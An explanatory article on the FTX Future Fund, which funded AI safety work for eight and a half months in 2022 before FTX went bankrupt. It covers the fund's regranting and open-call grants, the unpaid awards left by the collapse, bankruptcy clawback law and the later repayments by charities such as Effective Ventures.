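# The FTX Future Fund collapse and the risk of building AI safety capacity on money that has not arrived

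## What the FTX Future Fund was and how it ended

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety research and policy work. It opened in late February 2022 and ended that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. In those eight and a half months it became one of the largest funders of AI safety, and people left jobs, hired staff and founded organisations because of money it had promised or seemed likely to give. The episode matters again in practice because founders and employees of AI companies now expect to give away very large fortunes, especially since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The events of 2022 bear on how much a field should build before such money arrives.

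### FTX and its founder

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to buy, sell and hold cryptocurrencies. It was once the second-largest in the world, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded and ran it, and he also controlled Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund. Forbes put his wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, a figure cited in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a forum post from that November. Most of this was the estimated value of his stakes in his own companies.

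Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism went back to his student days. Members of the movement try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how their money and time can do the most good. One of its early recommendations was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. In *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk published by 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of that career-advice charity, recalled that the movement's organisers met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, made the case for earning to give to a student group at MIT. Bankman-Fried became a trader. In *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2022) recounted that he often told journalists earning to give was the only reason he had gone into finance.

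The association gave the movement a donor who said he would give away everything, and it gave him a reputation for selflessness. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that some of the goodwill towards FTX had come from ideas he had spent his career promoting.

Bankman-Fried's giving leaned towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilisation, such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. In 2022 most philanthropic funding of AI safety was classed as longtermist, so a donor's enthusiasm for longtermism mattered to AI safety researchers whether or not they held the view.

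### What the fund set out to do

In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead was chief executive, and the rest of the team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The money came mainly from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The team most wanted to find projects that could grow to the point of usefully spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

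In a post, the Future Fund described 2022 as a year of experiments in how to give money away. One was an open call for applications, with a deadline of 21 March. Another was regranting, in which a fund gives outside individuals budgets from which they recommend grants, and checks those grants only lightly. The team was also considering recruiting founders directly for projects it wanted to see started. It planned to continue or expand whatever worked, and to try something entirely different if the experiments failed. Careful readers could see that a second year of funding on the same terms depended on the results of the first. The team later added a note that it had no plans to reopen applications and did not know whether it would.

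*Open Thread 214*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, described the fund's plans less cautiously, saying it hoped to spend $100 million to $1 billion "per year". The fund had given those figures only for 2022.

The fund also had little institutional structure. University research offices commented on the launch post asking for the FTX Foundation's full legal name, address and charitable status, and the University of California, Irvine said it had been unable to confirm that the foundation was tax-exempt. None of this slowed the grants much. Kahn reports that, by the fund's own count, it had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

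### November 2022 and after

In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had promised that their funds would be secure, but had moved billions of dollars to Alameda. Prosecutors later said $8 billion was taken from customers to cover Alameda's losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

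The fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. In a public letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues (the rest of the launch team and Avital Balwit, who had joined later) wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded the grants. Most importantly for grantees, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to. The five offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity, since they had left the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

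Readers immediately began arguing about whether anyone should have foreseen the collapse. In comments under the letter, a former Alameda employee described bad trades and mismanaged assets in the firm's first months, before a group of staff walked out in 2018. Another commenter, whose organisation Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant, wrote that people in the movement had privately warned that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, though none of them had expected widespread fraud. The blogger jefftk (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, thought it mostly wrong to say that FTX had been an obvious fraud from the start. These positions are compatible, since some people had grounds to distrust Bankman-Fried but very few had grounds to think FTX was insolvent.

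The courts have since settled most of the facts. A federal jury in Manhattan convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. On appeal, the defence argued that the judge should have let the jury hear evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026, holding that he defrauded customers at the moment he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he could return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). He then petitioned the Supreme Court, again arguing that there had always been enough to repay customers and that they have now been repaid with interest (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court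 to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). Even if he were right about the assets, they would have done little to help grantees pay salaries in December 2022.

### Who else paid for AI safety work

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety both before and after the Future Fund. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The other funders were much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. More than $2 million of that went to the Alignment Research Center. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, but a good part of its budget came from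 Open Philanthropy, so it was only partly a separate source. AI companies also employed safety researchers, whose salaries do not appear in tallies of philanthropic money.

Accounts of the collapse often repeat that about 85 percent of the money came from two sources. The figure comes from *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* (Lewars, 2022), posted on 15 November 2022 by Jack Lewars, who ran One for the World, a charity that recruits donors. It refers to "expected funding" for effective altruism as a whole, including global health and animal welfare, and Lewars gave no separate figure for AI safety.

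His number matches a table that Todd drew up in July 2021 for 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). Todd estimated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruist causes. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion, together 84.6 percent of the total. Todd warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion and that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head. The figures were also sixteen months old when Lewars wrote, and they measure committed wealth, which can differ greatly from the amount granted in a year. Todd put actual giving at roughly $420 million a year, about 60 percent of it through Open Philanthropy, while the FTX founders were so far giving only millions.

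The same post's narrower estimate, that people had expected FTX to supply about 28 to 40 percent of longtermist grants in 2022, is more useful for AI safety. *FTX Future Fund and longtermism*, a forum post from that spring, put Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking at around $100 million a year, which was the least the new fund planned to spend in its first year. The 85 percent figure is therefore good evidence that people expected nearly all future money to come from two sources, but it is a poor guide to who was paying AI safety researchers in any given month. If FTX is removed from Todd's table and everything else stays the same, the share held by Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy rises from 49 to 76 percent. After the loss, the field's remaining projects depended heavily on one organisation's funding bar, meaning the lowest expected value for money at which a funder will still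 make a grant.

People could see that the FTX part of the table was fragile without suspecting fraud. Todd wrote in 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value in a market crash, and that the price would probably collapse if the founders tried to sell a large part of their shares. Lewars complained that people had acknowledged such risks but then ignored them in their forecasts.

How soon wealth in company shares can become grants depends partly on legal arrangements that matter for today's AI fortunes. After a stock market listing there is usually a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away. A donor may also give to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes an irrevocable gift now and pays charities later on the donor's advice. US law sets no deadline for those payments, so the donor may have given the money long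 before any working charity receives it.

### Awarded, paid and anticipated money

"Expected funding" can refer to sums that differ greatly in how certain they are. Suppose a funder agrees to give a small research group $300,000 over two years and transfers $100,000 at the start. The group's director thinks the work is going well and counts on a renewal of the same size. The $300,000 is awarded money, which the funder has announced or agreed to give. The $100,000 is paid money, the part that has reached the grantee. The renewal is anticipated money, which the director expects but the funder has not promised.

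At first the group spends $12,500 a month, so the award would last two years. Its runway, the number of months it can operate on cash it already holds, is eight months. Then the director, confident of the renewal, hires a second researcher and rents a bigger office, which doubles spending to $25,000 a month. At that rate the award would last one year, and the runway, measured from the first payment, is four months.

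If the funder fails just after that payment, an outsider adding up the damage would count $200,000 of awarded money that never came. The outsider would miss the renewal, because no document mentions it, even though the director hired in expectation of it. The new researcher and the office are capacity, meaning the staff, skills, organisations, premises and grant evaluators that let a field use money well. They are now stranded capacity, built for money that did not come, and must shrink, close or find another funder.

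Even the $100,000 may have to be returned. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the legal body that gathers what is left for the creditors) can sometimes demand back money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. This is called a clawback, and it can apply even if a grantee has already spent the money on salaries. Lewars warned of clawbacks within days of the collapse. He thought FTX's grantees were more exposed to them than if the grants had come from a registered charitable foundation.

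Kahn reports that the Future Fund had awarded $160 million by September, while the EA Forum's reference entry *Future Fund* puts grants over the fund's whole life at around $100 million. Neither figure separates what grantees had received from what they were still waiting for. Kahn also lists a $7.5 million pledge to Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global problems, but its trustees had turned the offer down after their own checks, and it never received anything.

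The investigative newsroom ProPublica was in the same position as the hypothetical grantee. Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother, had awarded it $5 million for reporting on pandemics. The first of three instalments arrived in February 2022. In November, ProPublica learned that the other two, due in April 2023 and April 2024, were on hold. Its leaders told the staff that they would use other income to keep the work going.

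## How the fund turned expected money into new projects

By mid-June 2022, less than four months after its launch, the Future Fund had awarded about $132 million in 262 grants and investments. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) broke the total down by channel, size and subject. They hoped to find methods that could later distribute far larger sums, so they judged each channel partly by how much staff time it took.

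| Channel | All grants | Under $50,000 | $500,000 or more | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 ($31M) | 110 ($2M) | 11 ($23M) | 60 ($11M) |
| Open call | 69 ($27M) | 6 (under $1M) | 14 ($15M) | 15 ($5M) |
| Staff-led | 25 ($73M) | 3 (under $1M) | 16 ($71M) | 1 ($5M) |
| Total | 262 ($132M) | 119 ($2M) | 41 ($109M) | 76 ($20M) |

The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly. The figures count money awarded, some of which was not due for a long time. In *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag*, a forum discussion after the collapse, a commenter wrote that a reasonable fraction of the grants they knew about were to be paid over several years.

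### Regranting

The regranting programme began on the day the fund launched. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, announced a first group of 21 regrantors, and by early April there were more than 100. Each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budget but could send in suggestions on a short form, and staff gave their views some weight.

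A regrantor looked for a promising person or project, handled all the discussions with them and sent the fund a recommendation. The staff approved recommendations by default, checking mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. They usually answered within 72 hours and then arranged the payment. Regrantors could recommend people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. The fund wanted them to use their personal networks to find opportunities its own staff would miss.

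Several of the rules favoured new projects. The fund was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already commonly supported. Regrantors' budgets expired after about six months. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects they had seeded. Regrantors who did well could also receive a bigger budget.

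The fund set aside more than $100 million for this experiment, and regrantors had used about $31 million of it by mid-June. More than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

Regranting excited the team most. They thought most of the grants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. They also estimated that about 80 percent of the money had gone to grants they would probably have made without deferring to the regrantor. They wrote that it was too early to tell whether the new projects and people would turn out well. One reader asked whether the fund's comparisons of staff time included the hours regrantors spent, which was a fair question because the programme moved much of the evaluation onto them.

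The fund did not publish the regrantors' names. Readers commenting on the update defended this, arguing that a public list would bring regrantors a flood of requests and make the system easier to game. One conceded that secrecy also risked nepotism and weak accountability. Manifund, a grantmaking platform that later adopted the regranting model, published regrantors' names and their reasons for each grant. At the Future Fund, someone who didn't know the right people had little chance of finding a regrantor, and after 21 March could not apply through the open call either.

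### The open call and the staff's own grants

Anyone could apply during the three-week open call. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and supported 69, or 4 percent. The first reviewers thought 20 percent of the applications deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund supported only 18 percent of those. Beckstead (2022) explained in a May post, *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, that two people had reviewed every application and that the fund had also consulted at least two subject experts on most of the successful ones.

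The team thought the open call had gone somewhat worse than expected, but that the return on money and time was still reasonable. It took about twice as long as they had hoped, largely because they spent so long debating borderline cases. They had wanted to attract technology founders who sympathised with the fund's aims but had never worked on them. Most of the applications that interested them came instead from people who already worked in these fields or belonged to the effective altruism community. The fund had also asked for projects that could grow very large, and some applicants requested tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The team said they preferred projects that "start out no larger than they need to be" and expand once they show results.

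A commenter doubted that the shortage of new founders proved much, because people with full-time jobs and no links to the movement had only three weeks to develop a proposal. Another reader followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. The shortage is therefore weak evidence about how many outside founders existed, but it does show that the fund's new projects came largely from people who were already in the same circles and would probably turn to the same few funders if they needed more money.

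The team listed changes it would consider for another round, including asking applicants for more information about their existing funding and pending applications to other funders. This would have helped the fund see which projects would depend on it entirely.

The remaining 25 grants came from the staff's own knowledge of the field and accounted for more than half of the money. Some of the largest recipients were:

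- Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, with $15 million
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, with about $14 million
- HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, with a $10 million investment
- the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships to talented high school students, with $5 million
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an office for effective altruist organisations, with $2 million

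The team had expected these grants to be good, but thought that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. They also did not think the approach could grow much. They reported that the results matched what they had expected. Beckstead had done similar work at Open Philanthropy.

### Small grants to many people and large budgets for a few

AI accounted for 29 percent of the fund's grants but only 15 percent of its money. The fund awarded more to biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and to building up effective altruism ($34 million). The AI total also leaves out some work that served AI safety. For example, Lightcone runs LessWrong, which hosts much of the field's discussion. Its $2 million staff-led grant cannot have been in the AI category, because the only staff-led grant there was for $5 million.

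Regrantors recommended 60 of the 76 AI grants. One of their largest grants of any kind was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. If the fund counted that grant under AI, as its description suggests, the other 59 averaged about $100,000. Many were far smaller. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. The open call added some larger awards, including $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

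Across all subjects, the 119 grants under $50,000 averaged about $17,000 and made up 45 percent of the awards but less than 2 percent of the money. The 102 grants between $50,000 and $500,000 averaged nearly $200,000, enough to pay one or two people for a year or more. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more averaged about $2.7 million and made up 83 percent of the money. Even in regranting, which the fund had designed to spread decisions widely, 11 grants accounted for about three quarters of the money.

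For an individual with a small Future Fund grant, the award might be most of a year's income, and losing it could mean going back to an old job, but another funder could replace it with very little money. An organisation with a budget of several million dollars had a payroll, contracts and often a building, and few funders could replace its income.

The Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place for an AI safety researcher with a small project to apply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 per grant. The Future Fund's 119 smallest awards together equalled less than three months of the Long-Term Future Fund's spending, while the 41 largest came to nine times what it paid out in all sixteen months. The Long-Term Future Fund also had its own applicants to support, so taking on even the small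 grants would have been a strain.

Some large awards also passed the risk on to people who may never have applied to the Future Fund. Longview was to use its $15 million for its own grantmaking. The Atlas Fellowship owed scholarships to students, and the ML Safety Scholars Program, which had an award of up to $490,000, offered as many as 100 students nine weeks of training in machine learning and AI safety.

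### Why recipients built for more than they had been given

A fixed-term grant can lead people to make decisions that last much longer than the grant. The fund had made more than 30 grants for developing talent or changing careers, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. The largest went to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley who had written a paper on the treaty banning biological weapons. A regrantor read it and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach, a new graduate, gave up a permanent job for a grant that would end. The team cited this as an example of why speed mattered, and the quick approval probably did make the difference.

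New organisations took a similar risk with more people. The fund awarded $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which would employ a director and a team of forecasters. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received $1.2 million to hire several key staff. A new organisation has no record to show other funders, and it usually needs to renew its funding before it has finished much work. The Future Fund steered regrantors away from groups that other funders already knew, which increased its chances of starting something new but also left it with more grantees who had no obvious second funder.

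The regrantors' pay strengthened this tendency. A regrantor who had seeded a project earned more if the Future Fund later supported it directly. This was a sensible way to reward good judgement, since regrantors gained little from starting projects that failed, but the published terms offered no similar reward for finding a project a different funder. Some regrantors looked beyond these incentives. One told the fund that the most valuable part of the role was encouraging people to start projects, even when another funder would suit them better.

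Applicants also knew how much the fund hoped to spend. In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund set no limit on the size of requests, and on its application form it asked how much money a project could productively use each year "at maximum scale". By mid-June the fund had passed its minimum target of $100 million for the year but had awarded only 13 percent of the $1 billion it said it could deploy. It expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, and more than two thirds of the regranting money was unspent. A grantee who read these figures could reasonably conclude that the fund had more money than good projects, and that a project with decent results would get more funding. But grantmaking slowed over the summer, and the total had reached only $160 million by September.

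The fund did not promise renewals. It described regranting as a trial that would run until about October, when the team would review it, though they guessed that it "should probably continue in some form". The closer grantees' spending came to the amount they had been awarded, the more they depended on renewal.

### The argument over abundant money

In the spring of 2022, people in effective altruism were already worried about the effects of so much money. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought the spending was probably very good overall but saw two dangers. Outsiders and some committed members found the free flights, dinners and retreats wasteful and self-serving. The money also gave people a reason to accept longtermism without examining it. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student learning that running a longtermist group brings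 pay and trips to conferences, and asked how hard that student would look for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organisers who were not convinced by longtermism but were "following the money".

Some readers thought frugality did more harm. The movement's reluctance to spend on things that seemed clearly worth the cost had put one of them off when they first encountered it. Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that living frugally had once been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, and that the movement now needed other signs.

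That April, a forum user called CitizenTen made a sharper complaint in *The Vultures Are Circling* (2022). The post said people were boasting online that they had only pretended to care about a cause to get a grant, and that some had set up chat groups to share ways of gaming applications. CitizenTen said they knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and called the Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 scholarships a strong temptation to cheat. But CitizenTen opposed stricter funding, arguing that it would make funders as cautious as ordinary institutions, that testing loyalty to the movement would produce a worse community, and that cutting grants to young people would waste talent. The post also said the problem was not yet real. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted to having only hearsay, anecdotes and conversations.

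Michael Townsend also wanted more evidence, but found the basic claim plausible because organising effective altruist groups might be one of the best-paid jobs open to a student. The Future Fund rejected 96 percent of applicants to its open call, which is evidence against the idea that money was easy to get. But the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37 percent of its applicants over sixteen months, and the Future Fund gave no acceptance rate for people who approached its regrantors. Nobody showed that dishonest applicants had taken a significant share of the money.

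In May, Beckstead answered the criticism by denying that the fund simply sent money to anyone who asked. After a recommendation, a staff member looked for warning signs, experts advised where necessary, a second staff member endorsed the grant and someone else gave independent final approval. Reviewers considered legal and public relations risks, harm to the community and interference with other funders' work. Beckstead did not mention a check on what a grantee would do if the fund stopped paying.

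One commenter, Peter Wildeford, asked whether putting FTX's name on the fund was a mistake, since a scandal at the company could also hurt effective altruism. Nobody at the fund replied. His question was about reputation, and most of the discussion that spring was about whether recipients would spend the money well, with little about whether it would keep coming.

In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), MacAskill argued that effective altruists should greatly increase their giving, though he was sympathetic to patient philanthropy, the view that donors should often invest their money and give it later. He was on the fund's team but wrote in a personal capacity. At a 5 percent return, the wealth committed to effective altruist causes would earn about $2 billion a year. If the Future Fund gave $300 million in 2022, he reasoned, that would be $1.2 billion less than the return on Bankman-Fried's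 and Wang's assets alone. He also argued that recruiting people had paid off spectacularly. By his estimate, the movement had spent about $200 million and raised more than $30 billion in potential funding, a ratio of 150 to 1. He expected a lower ratio without another success like FTX, but still well above 10 to 1.

Much of that $30 billion was the estimated value of FTX and related assets. MacAskill was therefore treating FTX's paper wealth both as money to spend and as evidence that spending on growth worked. He warned that total funding could fall sharply over five years, "especially if FTX crashes", but he still advised preparing mainly for the possibility of more money, because the movement could achieve more in that case.

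He supported this with an argument about option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. The movement could build organisations able to use large sums and later decide not to use them, but if it had not built them, it would lose years when the money arrived. The argument is persuasive for preparation that costs little to leave idle, such as a research plan or a list of possible founders. It is weaker for staff, who need salaries while they wait and may not be able to return to the jobs they left.

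MacAskill also gave a numerical example to show why funders should try many things. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, and one reveals a way to spend $100 million with 20 percent more effect than the funder's usual marginal grant. The grants cost $10 million, and the discovery is worth an extra $20 million. But the funder gains that $20 million only if it spends the $100 million. If the chance of the $100 million arriving is below 50 percent, the grants cost more than their expected return. The calculation also leaves out what the 99 unsuccessful grantees gave up to take part.

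80,000 Hours republished the essay as *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022). After the collapse, it added a note withdrawing its earlier praise of Bankman-Fried as a model for others.

The most detailed argument for faster spending on AI safety, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), appeared on 24 October. Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The funder's aim is to maximise the chance that things go well on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year, should spend between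 5 and 35 percent. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by about 2030 and making it safe was hard.

These results depended on how much money the funder had. Cook and Corlouer assumed about $4 billion for AI safety, growing by 20 percent a year at first. When they gave the funder a tenth as much, the better strategy in the model was to save until there was enough to make a real difference. In the model as they describe it, unspent money grows, and there is no risk that most of it will suddenly disappear.

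A donor whose fortune may collapse has a reason to hand money over early, while it still exists, but the same risk gives a grantee a reason not to hire people whose salaries depend on later payments. In 2022 people usually discussed both decisions together as spending faster. In a post of 30 September that survives in the Longterm Wiki, the newsletter writer Trevor Klee asked the fund to cut its giving drastically until it knew how to spend wisely. If the fund had followed his advice, the collapse would have left fewer new projects without funding. Making fewer awards and paying each one in full at the start would have been equally useful, because grantees would have had more runway, though they would still have been open to clawbacks.

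## Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

Because of the collapse, many grantees never received money the fund had awarded them, and those who had been paid might have to give the money back.

### How much money never arrived

Not all of the $160 million that the fund had awarded by September 2022 was lost, because many grantees already had their money. The best public estimate of the unpaid part is about $90 million, which Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* attributes to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The staff updated the fund's public list of grants only quarterly, so the $90 million may include awards made after 1 September. Subtracting it from $160 million is therefore not a reliable way to calculate what the fund paid.

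A second $90 million figure is easy to confuse with the first. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. It is unclear whether the foundation was counting payments or awards. If it was counting payments, and both figures are right, the fund had awarded about $180 million in all and paid half of it.

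The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 nonprofits that had together received over $200 million from the whole FTX group, according to court filings by an independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed (FTX Examiner, 2024). That total includes gifts unrelated to the Future Fund but excludes money the fund still owed.

Some of the awarded money would not have been paid anyway, because the recipients had declined it. Our World in Data had turned down its award, and so had MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation awarded $485,000 for work on bioweapon security. MITRE also asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. The unpaid share is therefore unknown. About half is a reasonable guess, but it rests largely on one anonymous source.

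### What grantees could do in the first weeks

Some grantees had agreements but never received their money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023) recounted that a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge told Reuters he had to drop out when his funding never came. Unpaid grantees could look for another funder, and those with a binding agreement might also qualify as unsecured creditors, people owed money by a bankrupt company that has not pledged any property as security for the debt. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained this within days of the bankruptcy in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), but warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors. Even a good claim would take years to pay out, so it could not cover a grantee's immediate living expenses.

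Grantees who had received only a first instalment had lost the later payments, and the estate might also try to recover the first. In December, ProPublica (2022) announced that it was ending its grant and would return the $1.6 million it had received. Returning the money might have been much harder for a smaller organisation. If the hypothetical research group described earlier had set aside its first instalment for FTX's creditors, its runway would have fallen from four months to nothing.

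A grantee who had received the full grant could stop spending what was left, keep all records and find out which company had sent the money. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit working on pandemic preparedness, received $350,000 in August 2022 and told Bloomberg News that it had not spent the money and had no immediate plans to. It had already spent an earlier grant of $25,000, which came from North Dimension Inc., one of the companies in the bankruptcy.

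People who were counting on a renewal had nothing to return, but without an agreement they also had no claim on the estate. They could only cut costs or find another funder. In November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from unpaid grantees, people who wanted to set FTX money aside, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted, but it did not guarantee funding.

### How a clawback works

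FTX's bankruptcy filing covered 134 companies. US bankruptcy law gave the estate two main ways to recover payments those companies had made before they failed.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from about mid-August 2022. It exists to stop a failing company from paying some creditors ahead of others. Open Philanthropy's counsel thought the estate would probably ask for the return of money paid in that period. A commenter who had spoken to other lawyers had the impression that such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another commenter pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter costs very little to send and the estate might send one even with a weak case.

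A fraudulent transfer claim was more dangerous. Section 548 of the U.S. bankruptcy code, *Fraudulent transfers and obligations*, covers transfers made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed, so every payment it had made fell within that period.

Despite the name, the estate does not always have to prove fraud. It can win by showing that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors. According to O'Brien, a federal appeals judge, it can also win without showing bad intent if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result. To recover 1Day Sooner's $25,000, for example, the estate would have had to show that North Dimension made the payment within the two years, got too little in return and could not cover its debts in May 2022.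 Whether 1Day Sooner knew of any wrongdoing would not have mattered.

Donations are unusually exposed to this kind of claim, because a donor does not normally get anything of financial value back. The same section protects some charitable gifts, but only gifts from individuals, so it did not help with money from a company. A charity still had several possible defences:

- **The company was solvent when it paid.** This was more plausible for older gifts than for those in 2022.
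- **The company did get something of value.** One commenter suggested that FTX had bought a better reputation. Another replied that the law asks whether the company's creditors were left any poorer, and good charitable work does not put money back into the company.
- **The money came through someone else.** Many grants came from the FTX Foundation, or from a charity that had received FTX money and passed it on. The estate can pursue later recipients too, but those who gave value in good faith, without knowing of the problem, have an extra defence.
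- **The estate sued too late.** It had two years from the filing to bring a case.

The foundation's grantees could still face demands for repayment despite the third defence. According to the FTX Examiner, the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, including several that mixed customers' money with the company's own.

Grantees that had already spent their grants could still face a claim, because the estate can demand the value of a grant instead of the particular dollars paid out. A charity that had spent $100,000 on salaries would need to find another $100,000, and anyone who donated it would in effect be paying FTX's creditors. Even before any demand arrived, cautious managers had to hold back money they already had, without knowing for how long.

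One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might have cost little and let them get on with their work. Open Philanthropy's staff said they did not expect to offer this. Another commenter pointed out that a grantee with a rich guarantor would be more attractive to sue and find it harder to settle cheaply.

The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down, eventually deciding that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it recovered. Until then, nobody outside the estate knew where they would stop, so small recipients had little reassurance. A member of Open Philanthropy's legal team wrote in its *FTX Examiner Report* of knowing many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

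The deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should have been safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. A commenter in New Zealand was less certain because the limit there is six years, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to recover one person's modest grant. Another commenter, finally free to use the money, gave all of it to GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly.

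### What charities paid back

By spring 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, roughly a third of what it had traced to charities. It had also sued Bankman-Fried, the FTX Foundation and others over more than $71 million in investments and donations to life sciences companies. By then it had settled with all the defendants except Bankman-Fried.

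The largest documented repayment by a charity close to AI safety came from Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In December 2023 its British and American arms announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (*EV updates*, the charity's own account). If the estate's $70 million includes this payment, the payment is more than a third of the total.

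The American arm paid most of it. *Habryka's quick takes* drew attention to the court filing on its settlement, and a commenter went through the details. The arm had received $22.54 million in 2022, mostly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, and about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. It repaid all of the 2022 money, and the estate gave up its claim to the earlier money. The commenter's best guess was that Effective Ventures had no workable defence for 2022 but a fairly good one for 2018, when Alameda may still have been solvent. The settlement was also good news for some of the groups the American arm had passed money to. The filing said that suing many of the smaller ones would not be worth the expense.

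Effective Ventures' British arm repaid $4,246,503. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that its trustees had acted quickly after the collapse, setting aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money they still held. They had also sought protection from the National Crime Agency in case the money was the proceeds of crime. Effective Ventures said that new donations would not go towards the settlements, and that any other money it used had the original donor's support. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud, though this did not reduce the amount repaid.

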